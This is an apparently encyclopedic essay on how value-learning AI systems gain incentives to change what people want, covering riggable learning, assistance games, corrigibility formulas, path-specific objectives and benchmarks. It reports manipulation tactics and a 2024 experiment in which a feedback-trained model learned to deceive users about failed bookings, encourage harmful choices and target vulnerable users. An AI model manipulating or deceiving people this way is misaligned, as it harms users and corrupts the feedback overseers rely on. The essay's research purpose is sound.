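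Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable. Suppose the donor's first answer is final and the AI can ask her at breakfast or in the evening. She has a 0.8 chance of saying A at either time, but her mood varies, so her two answers are independent. An AI that can't foresee her answers expects 5.2 whichever time it chooses, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because her two answers would differ on 32 percent of days, and on those days the AI's choice of time determines what she wants.

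Now give the AI a good enough model of her to know both answers in advance. It will ask at whichever time gets the answer B, and will have to settle for A only when she would say A both times, which happens on 64 percent of days. Over many days its average score rises to

$$0.64 \times 4 + 0.36 \times 10 = 6.16$$

The AI has gained almost a point without showing the donor anything. The donor and the question haven't changed, but the process is now riggable whenever her two answers would differ. Riggability depends on the AI's beliefs as well as on the person, so a way of learning that is safe for an AI that predicts people badly may become unsafe when its predictions improve. Armstrong had already listed tactics like this, such as choosing whom to ask, asking when people are tired, and using hypothetical cases that bring out the desired response.

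An unriggable process can also go badly wrong without any such foresight. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each reward function has a probability of one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps the rewards because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

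Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. Given a large enough set of possible environments, every unriggable process has a matching uninfluenceable one with the same average reward functions, and so the same best behaviour. But the matching process can be strange. In their running example, a child will become a banker or a doctor depending on what one parent advises. When both parents would say banker, the matching process assigns the child one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's, which is hard to see as the fact about the world that the child was trying to discover.

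They also ran the career example as a small simulation, on a grid with a pile of money (worth 10 to a banker), a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor), and a penalty of 0.1 per step. In one version, the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. The riggable agent went to the mother for an answer it could already predict, then went back for the money, and earned 9.5. A second agent, which treated the mother's answer as a fact to be inferred, went straight to the money and earned 9.9. In another version, both parents would say doctor. The riggable agent then asked neither of them and took the money, which earned it 4.9 by its own values, still divided between banker and doctor, but −0.1 by the doctor's reward function.

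The first of these detours lost the agent reward whichever career was right. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the reward functions of any riggable process can be relabelled so that the agent is certain to do worse by all of them.

### Testing for dependence on the AI's own values

These definitions require someone to specify the learning process and the AI's beliefs. Armstrong's *Optimisation in manipulating humans* explores an earlier, less formal test. If the person's final values depend sensitively on the values the AI started with, the AI has probably been steering her.

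In the donor's case, the designers could run the test by changing the units in which the AI scores flocks. If it scores one point for every five flocks, 10 flocks are worth only 2 points. An AI that can't influence her will still find that she wants the hospital with probability 0.8. An AI that can influence her will now push her towards the hospital, because the hospital is worth 4 points and the flocks only 2. The donor and the facts are the same as before, but she ends up with different values because of an arbitrary choice of units.

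This test avoids having to define manipulation, but Armstrong argues that an AI could pass it while completely manipulating the donor. The AI could turn her into a yes-man (his term) who agrees to anything it suggests. It would have reason to do this under almost any scoring rule, so she would become the same person even if the units changed. The test works only if the AI's one option is to turn people into fanatics for some particular cause.

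### Assistance games and the fixed reward

The incentive to change people's values does not arise in one well-known framework. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot share a payoff. The payoff depends on reward parameters, θ, that only the human observes, so the robot has to infer them from what the human does. Researchers now call these assistance games.

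If the donor's θ is fixed, showing her the footage doesn't help the AI. When she really wants operations, the AI scores nothing for rehousing hens, whatever it gets her to say afterwards. Showing the footage and acting on what she then says scores 2 in expectation, while asking honestly scores 5.2, so the AI has an incentive to find out what she really wants.

This result depends on the definition's assumption that θ is "static", meaning that nothing the robot does can alter it. The game therefore can't represent an AI that changes the donor's mind. If the footage does change her mind, an AI that relies on this model will treat her new answer as evidence of what she wanted all along. It won't plan to exploit this mistake, because its model rules out the possibility of changing what she wants. But if developers train a system by trial and error on people's real reactions, it can discover that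 certain replies lead to higher scores, whether or not anyone's model explains why.

Later work has kept the assumption in some form. *AssistanceZero* (2025) expands the set of possible reward parameters to about $10^{400}$, where most earlier experiments had around ten or fewer, but the game still draws one at the start. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's preference change from round to round, but only if the whole sequence is settled before the game begins. The donor could then grow fonder of hens over the years, but not because of anything the AI had shown her. The paper also proves fundamental limits on learning optimal assistance in an adaptive setting, where the sequence isn't settled in advance.

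*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) relaxes a different assumption, that people already know what they like. In its model, the human learns what she likes by trying options, and the robot deliberately influences how she learns so that the two of them do better than she would alone. If the donor has never found out how much she minds a hen's pain, showing her the footage may be this kind of help. But the model includes a payoff for the human to discover, and the problem with extrapolation left it unclear whether the donor has one.

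An AI with a fixed reward may still interfere with what a person reports. *Human Control*, a 2023 paper on shutting down AI systems, constructs a case in which an operator prefers one of three options, numbered 0, 1 and 2. If the AI manipulates him, he reports the next number up, or 0 if he prefers 2. The paper shows that if the AI assigns a higher probability to this sort of operator than to one who always reports accurately, its unique best policy is to manipulate him and then correct for the shift in his report. If he in fact always reports accurately, the AI corrects an error he didn't make and gives him the wrong option.

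### Values that can move a long way

Without a fixed θ, the goal of a value-learning AI may not determine what it should do. Roger Dearnaley named this difficulty in the title of a post from about 2023, *The Mutable Values Problem in Value Learning and CEV*, which appears on LessWrong's *value learning* page. The argument concerns an AI whose goal is to bring about whatever people value. People's values depend partly on their upbringing, education, culture and conversations, all of which a widely used AI will affect. There may then be many possible futures in which people hold different values but get what they value, and all of these futures satisfy the AI's goal.

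The donor has two such futures. In one she cares most about the hospital and the AI pays for operations, and in the other she cares most about hens and the AI rehouses flocks. An AI instructed only to satisfy her has no reason to choose one over the other. If its score also counts how much it delivers, it will choose the future with the hens, where it can deliver more (10 rather than 4). What she ends up valuing then depends on what is easiest for the AI to provide.

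When the AI changes her values, its goal is still "whatever she values", and only what that phrase refers to has changed. Agents with a definite goal generally have reason to protect it from change, but the goal hasn't changed here, so even a capable AI would not have that reason to resist.

How much this matters depends on how far people's values can change. Designers might accept small changes in the values an AI is meant to learn, but the changes could be large. Cultures already teach people to want quite different things, and more persuasive AI, drugs, brain implants or genetic engineering might widen the range. Values could also change in stages, and most people might approve of each small step even if those at the beginning would have been appalled by the eventual result.

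A defender of value learning can reply that people today care about what their descendants will value, so an AI that served today's people properly would notice the drift and prevent it. This is reasonable, but it gives present values authority over later ones, and some later changes will be improvements. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, says that AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes in values or prevent legitimate ones. Legitimacy here is whatever makes a person right to trust the result of a change of mind. The goal of satisfying people's values, whatever they turn out to be, does not distinguish between the two kinds of change.

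### Modelling people who change

Carroll and colleagues build changing preferences into the model from the start. In their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, an action by the AI can alter both the state of the world, $s$, and the person's cognitive state, θ. A single function gives the probabilities of both changes:

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Each cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$, so a person may score the same event differently before and after a change of mind. The standard model has only one reward function, which determines which policies are best. With several, there may be no policy that is best under all the reward functions a person could come to have, a situation Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous.

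Their main example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. Bob currently never wants to see them, and he gives the first one a score of −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives each further one +100. If the AI adds up his reactions as they occur, its total is −100 after one step, 0 after two, and positive from the third onwards, so it will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

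Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases where a person has two cognitive states and can't return from the second to the first. If the best long-run average score the AI can get is higher in the second state than in the first, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always move the person to the second.

Making the AI plan less far ahead removes some bad incentives but creates others, because some kinds of influence are rewarded immediately and do their damage later. Clickbait, for example, gets a good immediate reaction but gradually makes users disillusioned with what the system recommends. An AI that plans only one step ahead will always choose clickbait, which an AI that plans further ahead will avoid.

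The mathematics doesn't show that the Bob who has not yet seen any conspiracy theories is the one to trust, though most readers will feel that he is. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could also describe influence that looks welcome, such as an AI encouraging a reluctant Bob to take up exercise. Designers have to decide whose evaluation counts, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing so.

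| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The AI gains by making the person easier to please, as with Bob. |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything that came before | Earlier objections count for nothing, so the AI can gain from manipulation even with a horizon of one step. |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock in those preferences, or lead people into lives they come to hate. |
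| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each moment without the AI | It gives up on improving on that natural course, and can still favour unwanted influence. |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided that the AI leaves the natural course of her preferences alone | It rules out helpful influence too, and often permits only inaction. |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | It still favours influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait, and makes the AI less capable. |
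| Privileged reward | One supposedly correct set of preferences, such as a person's extrapolated volition | Someone has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still move people away from it. |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become, each of whom must find the AI at least as good as inaction | When those selves disagree enough, only inaction passes. |

With Initial reward, the AI keeps optimizing for the preferences Bob had when it learned them, so it will leave him alone if he hated conspiracy theories then. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one, and will pull him back if he loses interest.

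An AI can also change people in ways their starting preferences did not favour. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. Left alone he would never try, so an AI that scores outcomes by his ambition encourages him. Once he is a poet he hates it, and under his new preferences each further step lowers his score by 10 points. The AI changed what Derek wanted as a side effect of giving him the life he had asked for, and the change itself did not raise the AI's score.

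The two objectives that refer to the natural course of a person's preferences avoid locking any preferences in, but they rely on that course being good enough. Someone who asks an AI to help her get over a prejudice wants her preferences to become better than they would naturally. Constrained real-time reward would rule out this help because it amounts to a ban on affecting people's preferences, and in most of the paper's examples its only optimal policy is to do nothing.

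All eight failures come from toy examples with invented numbers. They show that each objective can go wrong, but not how often it would with real people. The examples also make the designers' task easier by assuming that the AI knows exactly how each action will affect each person. The objectives fail even then, so better measurement alone won't fix them.

Carroll and colleagues also compare these objectives with existing systems. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come closest to real-time reward. Language models are usually trained on human feedback by having people compare responses after reading them, which is closer to final reward. If the comparison is right, this training should sometimes teach a model to influence the people who rate it.

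### An experiment with thumbs up and thumbs down

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model already trained to behave safely. It held short conversations with other language models, which played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained it on the replies rated best and worst, then repeated the cycle with the updated model. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a rating for each reply, such as a thumbs up or a thumbs down, not comparisons between replies.

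The experiments used four kinds of conversation, with 128,000 different openings in total. In the therapy conversations, users said they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the model for supporting them, so it learned to encourage them. In the booking conversations, the model's booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk people out of the trip. In the political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user held, however extreme.

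The remaining kind comes closest to the donor's case. Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, asked the model for advice. Those who went ahead had a good experience and tended to give higher ratings in the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. It steered undecided users towards the choice that would make them easier to please, whereas in the other three cases it mostly exploited wishes and blind spots that users already had.

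The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy conversations, it appeared even when only 2 percent of users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The other 98 percent rewarded good advice. The model learned to use background details to tell the two groups apart and gave harmful replies only to the gameable users.

Williams and colleagues had trouble removing this behavior. Mixing in ordinary safety training made little difference, even when it supplied up to 75 percent of the data. Using another model to discard harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying and instead learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of merit) often showed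 no change after the harmful training. When only 2 percent of users were gameable, these tests showed no difference from the original model.

The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. The model nearly always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and it was quite often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. The researchers warn that such reasoning may not reflect what produces a model's answers. If it does, a rule that forbids influence only when the AI has a bad motive would not cover much of this behaviour.

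The experiment's main weakness is that no real people took part. The simulated users reacted according to prompts the researchers wrote, and the researchers accept that it is unrealistic to assume every would-be smoker has a good experience. Their defence is the 2 percent result, which requires only a few people to give such ratings. The effect also appeared in another model family, Gemma-2, including its largest version, which has 27 billion parameters. All these models date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's. The experiment shows that the incentive can produce manipulation in a trained system, but it is a poor guide to how often current products manipulate anyone.

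### What later work has found

Research since then has focused on sycophancy, and studies differ on how much training on feedback contributes to it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes the problem worse. It proves that sycophancy increases if sycophantic replies are overrepresented among those the reward model scores highly. The paper also cites a 2025 account in which OpenAI attributed a decline in a released model's behaviour to giving short-term preference signals too much weight. Because that incident involved real users, it is closer to the incentive in the donor's case than most laboratory evidence, although the fault was flattery, not an attempt to change anyone's values.

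*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. It tracks sycophancy through every saved stage of models whose developers have published their whole training process, and concludes that the behaviour arises mainly before preference training, when models learn to predict text and then to imitate example answers. It also argues that blaming preference training shifts responsibility from developers to users, even though developers gain from the extra engagement and users bear most of the risk.

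*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mixed. An analysis of one of Anthropic's preference datasets found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Another group found sycophancy in models before any preference training, but a later attempt to reproduce this on OpenAI's models failed.

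If sycophancy is mostly present before preference training begins, then its presence in current models is weak evidence that they have learned to influence their raters. But this wouldn't explain the results of Williams and colleagues. They started with a model that almost always behaved well in most of their settings, and its harmful behaviour increased as they trained it on users' own ratings. Preference training normally relies on paid annotators. The model usually knows nothing about them, so it has less opportunity to single out vulnerable people.

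Sycophancy is also different from changing what someone values. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* reports a comparison of 11 models, which affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48 percent of cases. Such a model would tell the donor she was right whether she favoured the hospital or the hens. It has no incentive to change her mind, because it can agree with her just as easily either way. An AI gains that incentive when it has to deliver something, because 10 flocks cost no more than 4 operations.

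## Could an AI be forbidden to change what people want?

If an AI can gain by changing what the donor wants, designers might forbid it to. The strictest version bans any effect on what the donor wants, but Carroll and colleagues found that this blocks much useful help. Max Harms tried a softer version in 2024, in trying to write corrigibility as a formula.

### A price on changing values

Harms starts from power, which he defines as how far a person's values shape the world through her actions. In his example, Queen Alice orders her favourite dish nine times out of ten, and the value she places on a dish can range from −100 to 100. Harms calculates her power as about 31 if her servants get 70 percent of her orders right, and about 56 if they get them all right. If they ignore her orders and read her favourite dish from her face, her power is zero, even though she always gets that dish.

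An AI that only tried to increase Alice's power would have no reason to leave her values alone. If it could make her more powerful by giving her entirely new ones, it would. Harms therefore multiplies the power that the AI adds by a measure of how close her values stay to what they would have been if the AI had done nothing:

$$\text{corrigibility}(\pi) = \text{empowerment}(\pi) \times \text{sim}\big(P(V \mid \pi),\, P(V \mid \pi_0)\big)$$

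Here π is the AI's policy, π₀ is the do-nothing policy, and V is the person's values. The similarity is 1 if she is equally likely to end up with any given values under both policies, and it falls towards 0 as the two distributions diverge. Harms has since warned that the formula as a whole does not work. The similarity term is still worth examining because it is about the simplest way to write down a ban on effects.

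Suppose the donor has a 0.1 chance of coming to believe that a hen's pain matters as much as a child's if the AI does nothing, and a 0.8 chance if it shows her the footage from the battery shed. One similarity measure that Harms suggests is $e^{-D}$, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the footage,

$$D = 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.1} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.9} \approx 1.36$$

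which gives a similarity of about 0.26. The AI will show her the footage only if doing so adds nearly four times as much to her power as leaving her values alone. The formula therefore puts a price on changing her values, and a large enough gain in power can pay it.

The penalty is the same whether or not she would welcome the change. Harms himself says that his measure discourages an AI from helping people change in ways they would want on reflection, even by something as harmless as talking about the history of philosophy. If such a conversation raised the donor's chance from 0.1 to 0.2, the similarity would be 0.96, so the AI would lose about 4 percent of its score. Harms offers the measure as a stopgap because he knows of nothing better.

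### What would have happened anyway

The comparison with doing nothing also causes a problem when other people are trying to influence the donor. Suppose a fundraiser plans to phone her next week and shame her into caring more about hens, and she asks the AI to screen her calls. If the AI did nothing, the fundraiser would get through and change her values. Screening the call therefore moves her values away from the baseline, and the AI incurs the penalty.

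A commenter raised this problem with Harms, who agreed and thought it was worse, because the AI could not even give her general tools for protecting herself. In the extreme case, it might have to manipulate her on the fundraiser's behalf, so that she ended up wanting what she would have wanted after the call.

Over longer periods, the baseline depends on a rather strange scenario. If an AI did nothing for years, its owners would presumably switch it off and build another. Harms points out that if the replacement would have gradually changed people's values, the actual AI would be under pressure to make the same changes.

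His tentative remedy is to make the comparison over a shorter period. Every minute, the AI would toss a quantum coin that gives it a tiny chance (he suggests 1 in 10³⁰) of freezing for that minute. Designers could compare the donor's values with what they would be if the AI froze. Since a minute without the AI rarely changes anyone's values, the baseline would be roughly what she values now, and the AI could screen her calls.

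But a baseline that moves with her also permits gradual change. Suppose the AI raises her chance of caring equally about hens from 0.1 to 0.8 by one percentage point a day, and compares each day with the day before. The similarity never falls below 0.999. Even multiplying all seventy daily similarities together gives about 0.98, compared with 0.26 for showing her the footage once. Harms wants the AI to care mainly about the present, which would give it no reason to plan a seventy-day campaign. But if its ordinary conversations happened to push her steadily in one direction, the penalty would be tiny.

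### Changing plans without changing values

Steven Byrnes, who works on making brain-like AI safe, thinks Harms understates how bad the stopgap is. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes objects that even straightforward true information can change what a person wants. An AI forbidden to change what people want would then have to keep quiet about most things.

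Harms replied in the comments that the penalty applies to changes in what people value for its own sake. The AI may tell him that a store is closed, which changes his plan to go there. But it should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering.

Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated the objection. He still couldn't use Harms's rule in his own work, because the methods he knows for giving a brain-like AI a goal seem to work only for simple, concrete goals, and the difference between what someone ultimately values and what they want as a means is complicated and abstract.

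Harms's reply deals with the store, and with the research summary if the donor already cares about suffering wherever it occurs. But stories about pigs can also be true, and whether a true story changes someone's plans or her values depends on what she already cares about. Carroll and colleagues doubt that existing learning methods can tell these two kinds of change apart. The donor also asks the AI how much hens and children should count. The rule allows the AI to tell her things that affect how she pursues her values, but her question is about the values themselves.

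### Foreseeing an effect and aiming at it

A more general argument counts against any ban on effects. The donor's AI can send the summary, the footage or the argument about what people owe one another, or it can stay silent, and in each case it knows how she will divide her money as a result. Even sending the summary as slides instead of plain text might change her response, and the AI would foresee that too. If knowingly choosing what someone will want is manipulation, then an AI with good enough predictions can't avoid manipulating people, whether or not it talks to them.

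A ban on effects avoids this conclusion by treating silence as having no effect. That is consistent but needs a defence, since the donor gives 10 percent partly because she has never read about hens, and silence keeps it that way. Refusing to answer also isn't quite the same as doing nothing. If the AI readily answers her other questions, she may take its refusal as a hint that she wouldn't like the answer. Designers would have to decide whether to measure effects against an AI that refuses or one that she never consulted.

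The argument also assumes that foreseeing an effect is the same as aiming at it. A doctor who tells a patient he has a tumour knows the news will frighten him, but she isn't telling him in order to frighten him. She would give the same diagnosis to a patient she expected to take it calmly. An AI can be tested the same way, by changing its predictions about how the person will react and checking whether its reply changes.

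Suppose the AI gives each reply a mark for how well it answers the donor's question, then adds λ points for every percentage point the reply would lead her to give to the hens. The scores below use invented marks.

| Reply | Mark for relevance | Predicted share for hens | Score if λ = 0 | Score if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 8 | 30 | 8 | 11 |
| Argument | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Footage | 5 | 80 | 5 | 13 |
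| Silence | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The AI sends the summary when λ is zero and the footage when λ is 0.1, although it knows the same things about the donor in both cases. Suppose it then learns that the footage would disgust her so much that she would stop giving to the hens. With λ at zero, it still sends the summary, because it was never using its prediction of how she would react. With λ at 0.1, it switches from the footage to the summary, which shows that it was choosing its reply for the effect on her.

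So the distinction holds even for an AI with perfect foresight, at least if designers can read its scoring rule. In a trained system, nobody has written down a λ. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests comparing what different people end up wanting instead. An AI whose goal is to make everyone want pink ponies will lead people to want them whether they love horses or hate them. If the AI is giving counsel, what people end up wanting will depend much more on who they are.

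Designers could try this on simulated donors with very different values, but the results would be hard to interpret. As the commenter recognises, good evidence also brings people to the same conclusion. And an AI could have a different aim for each person, such as whichever of their possible wishes is easiest to satisfy.

Ignoring effects also has a drawback. A considerate doctor thinks about how her patient will react, and chooses her words so that he won't be too frightened to accept treatment. An AI with λ fixed at zero couldn't take this kind of care. Designers could let it consider some effects, such as distress, but they would have to say which ones, and people's feelings about hens are closely connected with how much they value hens.

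### Leaving the value judgments to the person

Another approach is to restrict what the AI may talk about. According to *On The Formal Definition of Alignment*, a superintelligence should supply accurate data and valid inferences, and let the person choose her normative assumptions. It could work out how she can best pursue her values and explain this to her, but only she could change those values.

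Under this facts-only rule, the AI could tell the donor what researchers have found about hens, what each charity achieves with her money, and how any weighting she chose would divide the money. It would not recommend a weighting. This would be enough for many practical questions. For example, if she had already decided that equal pains matter equally in any species, the AI could answer most of her remaining questions.

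But the AI still has to select the facts. Suppose she believes that £100 would rehouse 10 hens or pay for 2 days of hospital care, when the true figures are 30 hens and 6 days. If the AI corrects both figures, she still has to choose between 5 hens and one day of care, because she had underestimated both charities by the same factor. If it corrects only the figure for hens, she thinks she is choosing between 15 hens and one day, and will probably give more to the hens. The AI has told her nothing false and has made her beliefs more accurate, yet it has moved her away from the decision she would have made with both facts.

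Requiring the AI to give her all the relevant facts would prevent this trick. But she couldn't read everything that bears on hens and hospitals, so the AI would have to decide what was relevant enough to include. That decision depends partly on what matters. Research on whether hens get frustrated when they can't build nests is highly relevant if frustration in a hen is a serious harm, but barely relevant if it isn't.

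Framing raises a similar difficulty. If 6 of every 100 hens in a shed die within a year, the AI can report the 6 that die or the 94 that survive. It can describe a cage by its area in square centimetres or by comparing it to a sheet of paper. All of these descriptions are accurate, and the AI has to choose among them.

Valid inference can change values more directly. Suppose the donor believes that equal pains matter equally, but also that a hen's pain matters less than an equal pain in a child. The AI points out that these beliefs conflict, which the rule allows, so she has to give one up. She may give up the second if the AI raises the conflict while discussing prejudice, or the first if they are discussing what parents owe their children.

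The essay does allow discussions of values if they are symmetric, meaning the person and the AI are about equally likely to change their minds. This would at least stop an AI from winning every argument. But the rule would be hard to apply to an AI that talks to millions of people, since it can't adopt all of their views. And even if both sides are equally likely to change their minds, one may change more than the other. The AI might concede a small point to the donor half the time, while she gave up something central the other half.

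In the comments, the essay's author says the proposal differs from coherent extrapolated volition because the AI never drives or predicts value change. A commenter doubts the two are so different. The author writes in the essay that manipulation might be justified in rare cases when someone's values are extremely dangerous, and the commenter argues that AI advisers would have to look ahead to recognise those cases.

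Designers can make selection and framing less dangerous by taking some of the choices away from the AI. For example, they could require it to give every donor the same summary in the same format, so that it couldn't tailor the summary to a donor's weaknesses. But then it couldn't tailor the summary to a donor's confusions either, and whoever wrote the summary would still have chosen what to include.

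### A test that rewards leaving values alone

Researchers have already scored language models against something close to such a ban. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that they take to support human agency, a person's capacity to shape her own future by acting. To test one of these, "Avoid Value Manipulation", they have a simulated user state a very unusual value, such as a strong attachment to palindromes, and describe a decision in which that value conflicts with an ordinary benefit such as money. A model scores well if it accepts the value and helps the user act on it, and badly if it steers her towards the ordinary benefit.

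If the donor said she gave only to charities whose registration numbers were palindromes, a model could score well by helping her find one. It could lose points for urging her to consider how much more good she could do elsewhere, even if everything it told her was true.

Sturgeon and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write 3,000 candidate tests for each behaviour and select 500. Another OpenAI model, o3, marked the answers by deducting points from ten. The average score for avoiding value manipulation was 42.1 percent, the highest for any of the six behaviours. Meta's models scored highest, with 56.2 percent, followed by xAI's with 52.0 percent. Anthropic's models scored lowest, with 25.1 percent, although they supported agency best across the six behaviours overall.

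Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that the average may be relatively high because supporting the user's agency and following her instructions lead to much the same answer here. This would also fit the results for xAI, whose models scored worst on two behaviours that most require a model to resist the user's request: leaving important decisions to her and declining to act as her partner or professional adviser.

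The benchmark treats facts differently. In "Correct Misinformation", the user includes one false claim in a paragraph and asks for nothing, and the model should correct it anyway. The average score was 39.6 percent. To do well on both behaviours, a model has to correct factual errors unprompted and refrain from steering people on values, much as the facts-only rule requires.

These scores measure what models wrote in reply to a single message from a simulated user, not whether anyone's values changed. Sturgeon and colleagues chose odd values to avoid political and religious disputes and the models' safety filters, so the results may not carry over to a question like the donor's. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

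A low score probably doesn't always indicate manipulation, either. Someone about to give up a large sum for a palindrome might want to hear, once, what it will cost her. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users may prefer assistants with lower scores, and they warn developers not to treat the scores as targets. They asked 468 people to assess 900 of the answers across the six behaviours, and these raters often disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The model o3 agreed better with the average human rating, at 0.58.

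### Taking the user out of the objective

A ban on aims starts from the AI's incentives, whereas the benchmark penalises steering whether or not the model gains from it. Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that if achieving any of an AI's goals involves its programmers or users, the AI has an incentive to influence them unless its designers specifically prevent this.

Yudkowsky (2016) explains where this comes from in a companion piece, *User maximization*. Suppose designers tell the AI to maximise the probability that it carries out the user's instructions. If the instructions are a variable inside this formula, the designers have told the AI to try to get easier ones. The AI that scored 10 by showing the donor the footage was doing this. The remedy is to make the instructions a constant outside the formula, so that the AI has to take them as given.

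This is harder when the AI will go on talking to her and learning from her. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to let the AI take account of what people want without gaining anything by changing what they want. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state that part should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Its main examples are people's preferences and political beliefs. There may be no correct ranking of political views, or it may be wrong to build one into a machine, so the proposal doesn't try to reward the AI for producing the right ones.

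The method uses a causal diagram. In the simplest case it has four points: the AI's action A, the delicate state Z (the donor's values), the rest of the world S (operations and hen houses), and the reward R. Arrows run from A to S and Z, and from S and Z to R. The AI can therefore raise its reward by changing the rest of the world or by changing the donor's values. It can have an incentive to control Z only if a path of arrows leads from A through Z to R.

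A path-specific objective removes the paths leading into Z when it calculates the reward. In their place, it inserts the values that the donor would have had if the AI had taken some default action, ā. Writing $\mathcal{U}$ for the total reward, the AI chooses the action a that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathcal{U}(a, Z_{\bar a})\,\right]$$

In the earlier example of operations and rehoused flocks, asking the donor honestly gave the AI an expected score of 5.2, while showing her the footage first gave it 10. Suppose the default action is to ask her without showing her anything. Under the new objective, the AI must evaluate showing the footage as though she would watch it and still want what she would have wanted without it. Showing the footage now also has an expected score of 5.2, so the AI gains nothing by doing it.

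The AI also loses nothing if her values change. If it earned an extra tenth of a point for vivid answers, it would show her the footage for that reason, and she would end up wanting hens rehoused. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such side effects remain possible. Their proposal differs from a ban on effects because the AI isn't trying to keep her values constant or to avoid influencing them. It can therefore teach her about philosophy without a penalty, but it can also change her values by accident.

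For this to be safe, the delicate state must also be "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right places but survives being fumbled with or even used as a hammer. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. How to prove stability remains an open problem. The donor's values are not stable if one piece of footage is certain to change them. If most of what people hear came from a few similar AIs, the influences on them might no longer point in many directions.

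The method also needs a good model of the donor. The AI has to predict what she would have wanted after the default action, because it can't observe this once it has acted differently. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't establish the effects their objective requires, except over a single step. Designers would therefore depend on the AI's simulation of how her values would have developed.

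They would also have to decide what belongs in Z. If it contains only her values, an AI that cares how she spends her money may still make her feel guilty, because guilt changes her behaviour without changing what she values. They could add her feelings and choices, but if they also add her beliefs, the AI gains nothing by helping her understand anything.

### Explaining without steering

Byrnes thinks this last problem defeats the whole approach, though he sees the appeal of an AI that gives people relevant information and has no opinion about what they end up wanting. He thinks the most important job for advanced AI will be to discover true and surprising things, particularly about AI safety, and explain them to people. A brain-like AI couldn't explain a new and unintuitive idea well without caring whether the listener understood it. It would have to notice where she was confused and look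 for a better way to explain the point. It would therefore be choosing its words for their effect on her beliefs, which are closely connected to what she wants.

One response is to let the AI care about some effects of its advice but not about what follows from them. A commenter on the essay applies this to people writing the document that sets out how an AI company's models should behave. An AI could help them understand the considerations without taking into account what they would then write or do. It might sometimes raise a concern unasked, if it did so openly. For example, it could leave a note explaining why it thought the obvious reading of a passage would lead to a worse document, but it should not frame the discussion to steer them towards another reading. The commenter admits that such short-sighted advice may be less useful.

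This kind of short-horizon advice depends on which consequences the AI may consider, and only indirectly on how soon they happen. Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example showed that an AI that plans only for the next moment can still manipulate people if it is rewarded for their immediate reactions. The donor's AI could check a week later whether she remembered what the research found, as long as it gave no weight to where she had sent her money.

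Another commenter makes a similar proposal in reply to Byrnes's objection. The AI would try to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments it had discovered, without trying to influence their conclusions. If they understood an argument but dismissed it because of a bias, the AI wouldn't look for a way around the bias.

In the donor's case, the AI might ask her to explain the research in her own words, state the strongest objection to it, and describe what would change if it were right. Someone who rejected the conclusion could do this as well as someone who accepted it. The AI could keep improving its explanation until she succeeded, and it would have no reason to prefer the wording that led her to give 30 percent over one that she understood equally well and that left her giving 10 percent. Because she chose the question, the AI also couldn't pick a subject in order to influence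 her.

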